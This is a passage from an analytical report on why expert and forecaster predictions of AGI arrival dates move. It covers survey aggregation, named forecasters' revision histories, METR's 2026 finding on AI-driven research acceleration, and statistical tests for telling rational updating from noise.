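| HLMI only | average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
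| HLMI and FAOL pooled | middle probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| FAOL only | average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

(His rerun of the old method gives 2110 for FAOL; the team's own figure is 2116.) The medians in the table span 63 years, nearly five times the change from 2022 to 2023, and all come from answers the same researchers gave in the same month.

Adamczewski does not claim that 2073 is right, and he rates his confidence that the median is the better way to combine the answers as "very low", even though the choice has a large effect. He more firmly advises against quoting a single year and recommends showing how much the respondents disagree. On his pooled figures, a quarter of them gave full automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, while another quarter gave it more than 60%. Disagreement on this scale is common. In a 2025 expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a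 quarter of respondents gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Many researchers don't seem to realise how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked how much people thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

The disagreement affects how much the forecasts swing as well as their level. Adamczewski finds that for FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the respondents form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. With opinion split this way, a small change in the size of the clusters could move the median from one extreme to the other, while the mean would barely move. Anyone tracking changes over time might therefore prefer the mean, whatever its other faults.

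In late 2023, our organisation would have kept its long programme whether it used 2047, 2073 or 2110, because all three dates were far more than eight years away, the upper limit of its inaction band. The choice of date would matter if the figures were closer to the band, because two defensible readings of the same survey could then support opposite programmes.

### Why the change can be more reliable than the level

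Repeated surveys can show the percentage change in a group's forecast even if the question's wording biases every answer. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads 10% too heavy still shows a 5% weight loss as 5%. Suppose a group's considered view is that HLMI is *T* years away, but the wording makes them report *kT* years. Nobody knows *k*, so the level is unreliable. But if their view changes from *T*₁ to *T*₂ while the wording stays the same, *k* cancels out of the ratio of the two reports, *kT*₂ / *kT*₁, which equals *T*₂ / *T*₁.

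The years by which a median moves do not have this advantage, because they still depend on *k*. The HLMI median moved 13 years and the FAOL median 48, which looks like two very different changes of mind. Measured as a share of the time remaining, they are almost the same:

| | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 | Fall in years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2060 (38 years away) | 2047 (24 years away) | 37% |
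| FAOL | 2164 (142 years away) | 2116 (93 years away) | 35% |

The FAOL date was nearly four times as far away as the HLMI date in both rounds, and the time remaining until each fell by a little over a third between rounds. The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, but it was already so near that the time remaining fell by roughly 40%, subject to rounding. The narrower tasks changed less. After the average shift, a task that was ten years away in 2022 would have been about eight years away in 2023, a fall of about a fifth.

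The versions of the survey therefore produce different dates for AGI but similar estimates of how much researchers changed their minds. This agreement between HLMI and FAOL is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate surveys would be, because both questions went to random parts of the same pool of researchers. If the pool had changed, or if everyone in it had been caught up in the same excitement, both medians would have moved together. The factor *k* could also change over time, since a researcher who had spent 2023 using ChatGPT might have understood "every task" differently from one who had answered before it existed.

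Comparisons between surveys that use different methods lack even this advantage. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050. If we place that result before Grace's, experts' forecasts appear to move more than ten years later by 2016 and then back by 2023. But Müller and Bostrom surveyed different experts and asked different questions, so the early swing may never have happened.

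### What the surveys can show about volatility

Each round draws a new sample, so old answers can't slow changes in the median as they do on Metaculus. Everyone who answered Grace's survey in October 2023 gave their opinion that month, and few had an earlier answer to defend. Respondents are working researchers, and most have no particular interest in forecasting. Their HLMI date moved earlier at around the time the Metaculus medians fell, so the Metaculus fall is unlikely to be due only to new people joining the site.

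However, a new sample doesn't correct for a mood that respondents share. All 2,778 had lived through the same year of news. If they overreacted to it, they probably did so together, and a larger sample would only have measured the overreaction more precisely. The survey is good evidence that opinion moved, but it doesn't show whether a well-informed forecaster would have moved as far.

There have also been too few rounds to give a useful figure for volatility. The HLMI median moved 14 years in total from 2016 to 2023, or about two years per calendar year, but it moved at a sixth of a year per year until 2022 and at about eleven years per year after that. Researchers' opinions may have moved more before 2022 than the survey shows. The median on Metaculus's question about weakly general AI rose by some fifteen years and then fell again between two rounds of the survey. If researchers' opinions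 had done the same, the survey would have recorded almost no change. Two revisions, both to earlier dates, are also too few to establish much about whether revisions tend to reverse.

Because different people answer each time, the survey cannot show how individuals change their minds. The median might have fallen because nearly everyone moved a little, or because a minority changed their views completely. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by surveying a standing panel and tracking its members' answers over time, though it still has to choose whom to include. In spring 2026 it asked when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public.

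Other recent surveys cover policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey from that November in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. This may well reflect shorter timelines, but it doesn't give a date to compare with 2047.

The delay between running a survey and publishing it may be the most serious limitation for an organisation that wants to act on a forecast. Grace's team published the 2023 results within about three months, but took about twenty-one months to publish those from December 2024. In that time, Metaculus's median for its harder AGI question moved more than three years further into the future and then most of the way back. An organisation that relied on the survey would have learned only in autumn 2026 what researchers thought in December 2024,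 before either shift.

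## Published revisions by named forecasters and their stated reasons

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have publicly forecast AGI dates for years, so readers can compare each man's forecasts over time. In January 2026 their group, AI Futures Project, collected their median forecasts going back to 2018, along with the reasons they could still remember. They now define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

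### Two records

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Basis or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | inferred later from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | inferred later from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | date given for a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | none recorded |
| December 2022 | 2027 | none recorded; he was then at OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic |
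| August 2025 | end of 2029 | a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | none recorded |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | faster progress in coding |

| Date of forecast | Lifland's median | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | distrust of a field that attracts people with short timelines |
| July 2022 | 2050 | surprisingly good test scores |
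| January 2024 | 2038 | probably GPT-4, among other things |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | partly the company he was keeping |
| December 2024 | 2032 | early results from a new model of timelines, and more test scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | the finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | corrections to that model |
| November 2025 | 2035 | early results from its replacement |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | as above |
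| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | faster progress in coding |

The last row of each table comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which both men moved their TED-AI medians earlier by about a year and a half.

Kokotajlo's largest revisions are based on his least reliable figures. Between 2018 and early 2020 he raised one probability by ten percentage points, which moved his inferred median 20 years earlier. By November 2020 it had moved another 20 years earlier, but by then he was forecasting a point of no return. This is when people can no longer change how things turn out, and it might come well before AGI. He recalled that his median for AGI itself was about 2029 in summer 2021, so most of the drop was probably a real change in his timelines.

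The record of reasons is also incomplete. Lifland has forgotten exactly why he moved his median forecast from 2050 to 2038, and then to 2035. Those two revisions account for 15 of the 29 years by which his median fell between 2021 and April 2025.

Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo pushed his median AGI forecast later by nearly three and a half years. Lifland pushed his later by four years between April and November 2025. Both then moved their forecasts earlier again, at roughly the time the general mood among forecasters changed. Forecasters could have been responding to the same evidence or influencing one another.

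Our organisation has an inaction band of three to eight years. If it had followed Kokotajlo, it would have dropped its students in mid-2024, because his median of 2027 had come within three years, even though he revised nothing that year. If it had followed Lifland, it would still have been running the long programme in April 2026. The choice between these two colleagues, who share a model, would have mattered more than any revision either made in that time.

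### The false swing of January 2026

In December 2025 the group released a new model, and newspapers reported that a leading expert had pushed back the predicted end of the world. AI Futures Project traced the errors in articles by the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and others. Reporters had mistaken 2027, the year the *AI 2027* scenario reaches AGI, for the old forecast, and a date from the new model's website for the new one.

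The old figure, 2027, was Kokotajlo's mode; his median was already 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the story's original date because 2027 was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

The new figure came from the website's default run of the model, which used Lifland's parameters rather than Kokotajlo's. Lifland expects AGI later than Kokotajlo does. The figure also wasn't strictly a median, because the site set every parameter to its median and ran the model once. That does not generally give the same date as the median of many runs in which the parameters vary.

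A reader who compared 2027 with Lifland's AGI median of January 2035 would have seen a delay of seven and a half years, but since April 2025 Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years and Lifland's about three and a half. The group concedes that it did not prominently display its old medians or new mode, and it has since changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters.

### Why they moved

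Lifland's July 2022 revision is the clearest example of a forecaster responding to new evidence about AI. He brought his median forecast forward by ten years after models did much better than he had predicted on MATH and MMLU, which test mathematics and general knowledge.

The April 2026 revisions rested mainly on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. By early 2026, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*, it was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo cut his own estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon, at 80% reliability, that he thought an AI would need before it could replace a company's programmers.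 He cut it from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. Suppose models can now do one-hour tasks, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon would then take about 12.6 doublings, or five years and nine months at 5.5 months each. Reaching a one-year horizon would take 11 doublings, or three years and eight months at 4 months each. Of the 25 months saved, 19 come from the faster doubling, which is at least a measurement, and 6 from the lower requirement, which is a judgement. In the group's full model, AI also speeds up its own development, so both times are shorter, and Kokotajlo's median for replacing programmers moved by about 18 months rather than 25.

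Some of this evidence was already old by April. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that year's doubling time at about 135 days, or 4.4 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached almost the same figure eight months later. But Greenblatt had thought that models might be managing eight-hour tasks by then, so he saw progress as only somewhat faster than usual. After talking to him, Kokotajlo moved his median later. A few months of data may have been too little to establish a trend, and METR changed its set of tasks between the two estimates. Even so, forecasters responded to nearly the same doubling time with later dates in 2025 and earlier dates in 2026, depending on what they had expected.

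Corrections to a model can move a forecast even when nothing about AI has changed. The model behind *AI 2027* came in two versions, with medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does any coding task a company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland himself said 2030, to allow for the model being wrong. The model then needed correcting, and the group acknowledged in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that an outside critic's points had helped with its replacement. The replacement, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the years before coding was fully automated. METR's evidence contradicted this assumption in November 2026.

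Deference to other people is harder to separate from other reasons for a revision. Kokotajlo said in February 2025 that Lifland and Jurkovic's argument had convinced him, but added that this was probably because recent events had already shaped his intuitions. We can quantify this deference using *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026. Its method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2 and that AI could replace the programmers when it reached 20. Uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. At his doubling time of five months, that takes until May 2028.

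Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, even after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used a more cautious five months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's judgement. The same calculation with 3.5 months gives November 2027, about six months earlier than with five.

These forecasters talk to each other constantly and borrow each other's estimates. So when several of them revise their timelines in the same direction, their revisions should count for much less than if they had reached them independently.

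### Changed milestones and a new condition

The milestone has changed often enough to make some comparisons meaningless. Kokotajlo's figure for November 2023 was the date by which AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, and his figure for April 2025 was for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI progress feeds on itself. The group's updates in 2026 use three milestones:

| Milestone | Condition |
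|---|---|
| Automated Coder | a leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human team without AI |
| TED-AI | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

For the Automated Coder, at least, the 2026 series is continuous up to August:

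| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The group described the August change as slight. But by Kokotajlo's figures, the time remaining fell from a little over two years to fifteen months, and only four months of that drop came from the passage of time. The forecasters also disagreed far more about the late end of the distribution than the early end. Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

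In August the authors also stated that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier supporting material had implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, but some of them had been assuming no slowdowns, so nobody can tell how much of the August change comes from the new condition. The condition matters a good deal for planning, because the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year is lower once possible slowdowns are included. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by some year without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 45%.

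A change of milestone can hide a swing in a forecast as well as create the appearance of one. Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder and his November forecast for the much harder Superhuman AI Researcher both fall in 2027, but in August he expected the Superhuman AI Researcher about a year later.

### A team with nearly the same members

Forecasts by the team Samotsvety offer a check on some of these problems. Nearly the same people forecast AGI in 2022 and again on 21 January 2023. The team's record comes mostly from questions about politics and technology that resolve within a year. In 2023 it defined AGI as a system that could pass for a very well-informed person with access to experts, even when judges were trying to expose it.

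In 2022 the team gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042 and a 73% chance by 2100. In January 2023 its average forecasts were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. A straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives about 50% by 2042, some 18 percentage points higher than the team's forecast months earlier. The members described their earlier figures as "a bit lower", but the same rough method puts the old median around 2067, 25 years later than the new one, though the true old median was probably somewhat earlier.

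The members' reasons included using the latest systems and seeing what other people were building with them. They cited reports that Microsoft might invest more in OpenAI, which is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. They had also changed their method, relying less on general rules for estimating the chance of something that has never happened and more on thinking through AI progress year by year. The new method might have been better, but they could have adopted it at any time.

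The eight members' medians were 2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 and 2060, with a mean of 2041. If the two members with the latest medians had missed the meeting, the mean would have been 2037. The members agreed more closely on when the chance would reach 10%, with all eight giving dates between 2025 and 2028. Samotsvety thanked Lifland, among others, for contributing, so even this team isn't fully independent of the record above.

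### November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's combined index of tests.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's finding that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits the 1.7-fold AI-driven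 speed-up that Lifland and colleagues took from the report.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a speed-up of that size is more dramatic than it sounds. Capabilities grow through more computing power for training and through better methods. If overall progress doubles in speed while computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling it requires nine times the labour. The easy ideas also run out sooner. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, estimates a tenfold speed-up of researchers but is very uncertain about the figure. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, said twelvefold.

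In the August update, less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the group's, had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Three methods of forecasting the Automated Coder had also given similar dates in that update, which made the group somewhat more confident, but this agreement did little to guard against error.

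How far a forecaster should move after a surprise like this depends heavily on how reliable the measurement is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she was 90% confident in a model that put the chance of the speed-up at 4%, and 10% confident in a rival model that put it at 50%. If she learned for certain that the speed-up had happened, her confidence in the rival should rise to 58%. But she has learned only that METR *estimated* it. If METR had a one in five chance of producing such an estimate when the true figure was lower, her confidence in the rival should rise to only 22%. Outsiders can't easily judge how reliable METR's estimate is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

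Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast a lot. They kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs they had kept. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Most of these methods start from Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so their agreement deserves no more trust than the agreement in August did.

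### Objections to the November revision

The most damaging reply came from a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, on the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Nearly all of the Epoch index's roughly twofold acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate until late 2025, when they also began to rise about twice as fast. If coding agents had caused a further acceleration, the leading score should now be rising at four times its original rate, and it isn't. Perhaps Anthropic just got the same one-off gain from reasoning training a year later. This would also help to explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when other companies are included. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Its reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause are redacted.

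Lifland and colleagues partly answer this objection. They calculate that even if progress never accelerates again, continuing at the recent rate would still produce a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. The objection weakens forecasts of what happens afterwards more, because those depend on AI continuing to speed up its own development.

The shape of the graph is also disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the models Anthropic has released, taken alone, could show a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted well. That is still an acceleration, though smaller than METR's 1.9.

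Tadepalli (2026, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, and thinks growth in the computing power used for experiments is a likely cause. He also argues that the report is evidence only about automating AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. METR's evidence has no bearing on that step, so it gives them little reason to change their minds. I find this the strongest objection to the 35–65% figure, but it leaves the forecast for AI researchers mostly intact.

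In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) similarly updated strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. A near-doubling of progress through extra labour counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit progress from the start, but the shortage could still begin to limit it later.

Other critics thought the revision was overdue. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, but thought many were making updates they should have made months earlier. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR reported. It was reasonable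 to discount a company's claims about itself until an outsider had checked them, but it is harder to explain why public evidence kept surprising people in the same direction. Cotra made her predictions for 2026 on 14 January, but wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that by February the ones about software engineering already looked much too conservative.

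## Statistical tests that separate information from noise

Forecasters who update correctly on evidence are unlikely to revise their forecasts in certain patterns, no matter when AGI arrives. Economists have built several tests on this idea, and most require only the forecasts.

### Why a probability should not drift

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030. If she expects next month's evidence to raise this to 45% on average, she has reason to say 45% today. Her current probability must therefore equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

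A forecaster may be able to predict the direction of her next revision even when the expected change is zero, though people often assume otherwise. Carlsmith (2023) gives an example in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. It concerns a catastrophe caused by AI, but the arithmetic is the same for any event. Someone thinks it 80% likely that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Today they should put it at 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). They can be 80% confident that this figure will soon rise, but the likely rise is 8 percentage points and the unlikely fall is 32. The expected change is zero because 0.8 × 8 equals 0.2 × 32.

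The same rule limits how far a forecast is likely to move. You should never think there is more than a 50% chance that your probability will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030 should see at most a 20% chance of ever raising that to 50%. The limit is much looser for forecasts that start higher. When Samotsvety raised its estimate of the chance of AGI by 2042 from 32% to about 50%, the rule allowed up to a 64% chance of a rise that large, so the size of the revision isn't evidence of a mistake.

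Carlsmith suspects that he broke the rule himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and he more than doubled it soon afterwards. He thinks this was partly because he reacted to things he had already predicted. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the new ones. A timeline forecaster would make the same mistake if she predicted in January that models would manage day-long tasks by summer, and then moved her AGI date years earlier when they did. She should move it a little, because she wasn't certain they would, but her forecast already accounted for most of that evidence.

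### Why the median date drifts anyway

The no-drift rule applies to probabilities, not median dates. Suppose everyone knows that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. The chance that it hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half at about 6.6 years, so the median is that far away. If AGI hasn't arrived a year later, the yearly chance is still 10%, so the median is still about 6.6 years away and its date has moved one year later.

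| Start of year, still no AGI | Chance of AGI by end of 2033 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 52% | mid-2033 |
| 2028 | 47% | mid-2034 |
| 2029 | 41% | mid-2035 |
| 2030 | 34% | mid-2036 |
| 2031 | 27% | mid-2037 |
| 2032 | 19% | mid-2038 |
| 2033 | 10% | mid-2039 |

Both forecasts move steadily in one direction, and the forecaster has made no error. The probability still obeys the rule. At the start of 2027 it has a 10% chance of jumping to 100% within the year and a 90% chance of slipping to 47%, which averages to 52%. The median has a 90% chance of moving one year later and a 10% chance of moving about six years earlier, so on average it moves later by roughly 0.3 years. (The mean date, here ten years away, would not drift.)

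The median drifts faster if the yearly chance is unknown, because each year without AGI is also evidence that the chance is low. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a model of this kind, which counts the 65 years from 1956 to 2021 as 65 failed attempts at AGI and uses them to estimate the chance of success in the next year. As a simpler example, if a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, her median is about six years away. After one year without AGI, she leans slightly towards 5% and her median is 6.4 years away, so the median date is nearly a year and a half later than it was.

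Lopsided prospects like these are common. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who, in January 2022, gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Because she thought he would probably win, she should have expected most of the news to favour him. A good week might have raised her forecast to 63% and a bad one lowered it to 54%, with good weeks twice as likely. Forecasts like hers usually rise in small steps and occasionally fall by a larger amount, though many forecasters never experience such a fall. Lewis concludes that steady movement in one direction is an unreliable sign of irrationality.

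A test for noise should use the probability of AGI by a fixed date wherever one is available, and it should account for both the size and the direction of each revision.

### How much a probability should move

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns the no-drift rule into a test of how much a forecaster changes her mind. It defines the movement of a forecast as the sum of its squared changes, and measures her uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability she gives. Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. If she updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

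To prove this, let today's probability be *p* and the next one *q*. The no-drift rule means that *q* averages to *p*. The expected squared change is the average of (*q* − *p*)², which simplifies to the average of *q*² minus *p*². The expected fall in uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*) minus the average of *q*(1 − *q*), which also simplifies to the average of *q*² minus *p*². The two are equal at every step, so their totals over many steps are equal too.

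Two coin tosses illustrate this. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50%, then goes to 0% or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

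A forecaster who revises her forecasts a lot should, on average, end up much more certain. If she keeps revising them but remains just as unsure, she is probably reacting to noise.

In an invented example, a forecaster puts the probability of AGI by 2030 at 0.20, then 0.50, 0.35 and 0.60. The changes are 0.30, −0.15 and 0.25, and the sum of their squares, 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0625, gives a movement of 0.175. This is more than the 0.16 she should have expected at the start over the whole life of the question. Meanwhile, her uncertainty, p(1 − p), has risen from 0.16 to 0.24.

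### Why one path can't convict a forecaster

The equality holds only on average, so this result could also come from correct updating if the evidence really did point first one way and then the other. Under Augenblick and Rabin's general bound, a forecaster who starts at 20% and updates correctly has less than a 5% chance of moving by more than about 2.2 in total. Exceeding that would take about a dozen swings from 20% to 50% and back. The bound is cautious, and Augenblick and Rabin believe the true limit is much lower, but a movement of 0.175 is far below the bound.

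Too little movement is even weaker evidence of a forecasting error. Suppose a politician will win as long as he avoids a gaffe. His chances rise slightly every quiet day, so someone who tracks them correctly may go from 50% to certainty with almost no squared movement.

A specific pattern can be much less likely than the general bound suggests. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay worked out the chance of a forecast going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise can be at most two-thirds likely and each fall at most seven-eighths, so the chance of the whole sequence is below half a percent. However, this counts against a forecaster only if someone specified the pattern beforehand, because almost any detailed path looks improbable afterwards.

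The remedy is to pool many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the usual statistical approximation becomes reliable when the starting uncertainties add up to at least 3. At 20% each question contributes 0.16, so this requires about 19 independent questions, followed until they resolve. That is enough to make the test valid, but it will still miss most faults of ordinary size. In their simulations, forecasters began at 50% and received signals that pointed the right way three-quarters of the time. The test caught biased forecasters this often:

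| Independent questions | Treats evidence as 1.2 times as strong as it is | Treats evidence as 0.85 times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 13% |
| 30 | 23% | 25% |
| 100 | 62% | 63% |

Even an unbiased forecaster fails the test about 5% of the time, so you need a hundred questions or more to have a reasonable chance of detecting a moderate bias. There aren't that many independent questions about AGI, because the same news moves forecasts of AGI by 2030, AGI by 2035 and an automated programmer by 2028.

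The test works on ordinary forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors probably don't explain the excess, because they would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%. Individuals also differed consistently in how much excess movement they showed. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, the correlation between their excess in the first and second halves of a year was 0.71. An organisation could therefore use a forecaster's record on questions that resolve to learn something about how jumpy her AGI dates are likely to be.

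Small errors also accumulate when someone forecasts often. If each report contains an independent error with variance σ², every step adds 2σ² to the expected excess movement. If σ is five percentage points, this adds 0.005 per step, or 0.18 over three years of monthly forecasts. Without these errors, a question that starts at 20% has an expected movement of only 0.16 over its whole life.

Dates are harder to test than probabilities because they have no bounds. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much it can rationally move. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected dates could be the likely result of correct updating in some situation. Judging the swings therefore requires knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. If she updates correctly, the expected sum of squared changes in her mean date equals the expected fall in the variance of her distribution.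 With a standard deviation of ten years, the variance is 100, so she should expect squared changes totalling 100 before she learns the answer, about as much as eleven revisions of three years each. Medians follow this rule only roughly, but a three-year revision is still small for someone whose plausible dates span decades.

Another year of evidence can widen a forecast's range. A reader asked AI Futures Project whether another year's data should reduce the uncertainty in its forecast of automated coding. One of the forecasters replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily grow. If progress is slower than expected, the forecast moves to later years, when computing power and research staff grow more slowly, so the possible dates spread out.

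### Reversals and runs

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a simpler test of whether one revision predicts the next. For a fixed event, the correlation between successive revisions should be zero. A negative correlation means revisions tend to reverse, which suggests noise, while a positive one means they tend to continue in the same direction, which suggests that forecasters underreact to new information.

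Underreaction produces runs of revisions in the same direction. Suppose new evidence should move a forecast from 20% to 40%, but the forecaster closes only half of the remaining gap each month. Her forecast rises to 30%, then 35%, then 37.5%, in revisions of 10, 5 and 2.5 points, each half the one before.

The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko instead compare revisions with later errors. After moving up 10 points in her first revision, our forecaster is still 10 points too low. In general, if she closes a fraction *g* of the gap each time, the remaining error is (1 − *g*)/*g* times her latest revision. A reader who knew *g* could correct her forecast by moving it further in the same direction. But estimating *g* this way requires known outcomes, so nobody can yet do it for AGI.

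An average of many forecasts can underreact to evidence even if every forecaster is rational. If ten people each find a different piece of evidence that justifies moving from 20% to 30%, the average rises to 30%, but someone with all ten pieces would go much higher. A platform's median may therefore keep moving in one direction only because information is spreading among forecasters.

The results of these tests depend on the interval between forecasts. The same series can reverse from day to day but keep moving in the same direction from month to month. The tests are also unreliable when revisions vary a lot in size, as revisions of probabilities usually do. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations with 100 questions, the standard correlation test wrongly rejected perfectly rational forecasters 67% of the time. Versions that allow for the varying sizes avoided this problem, but they detected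 biases much less often than the movement test did.

*Is Metaculus slow to update* tested the idea on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Overall, a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next, contrary to the blogger Scott Alexander's complaint that the site's forecasts seemed to move predictably in one direction. The reversals were strongest on questions with few predictions, where one person's odd answer can shift the median until others correct it. The busiest questions showed slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, though the author wasn't sure it was real.

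The AGI questions are among the busiest on the site. If they behave like the others, a one-point rise today predicts a further rise of 0.1 points tomorrow, far too little to plan around. But a daily test of short-lived questions can't detect a swing in sentiment that takes a year to build and another year to fade.

### A moving target seen through noise

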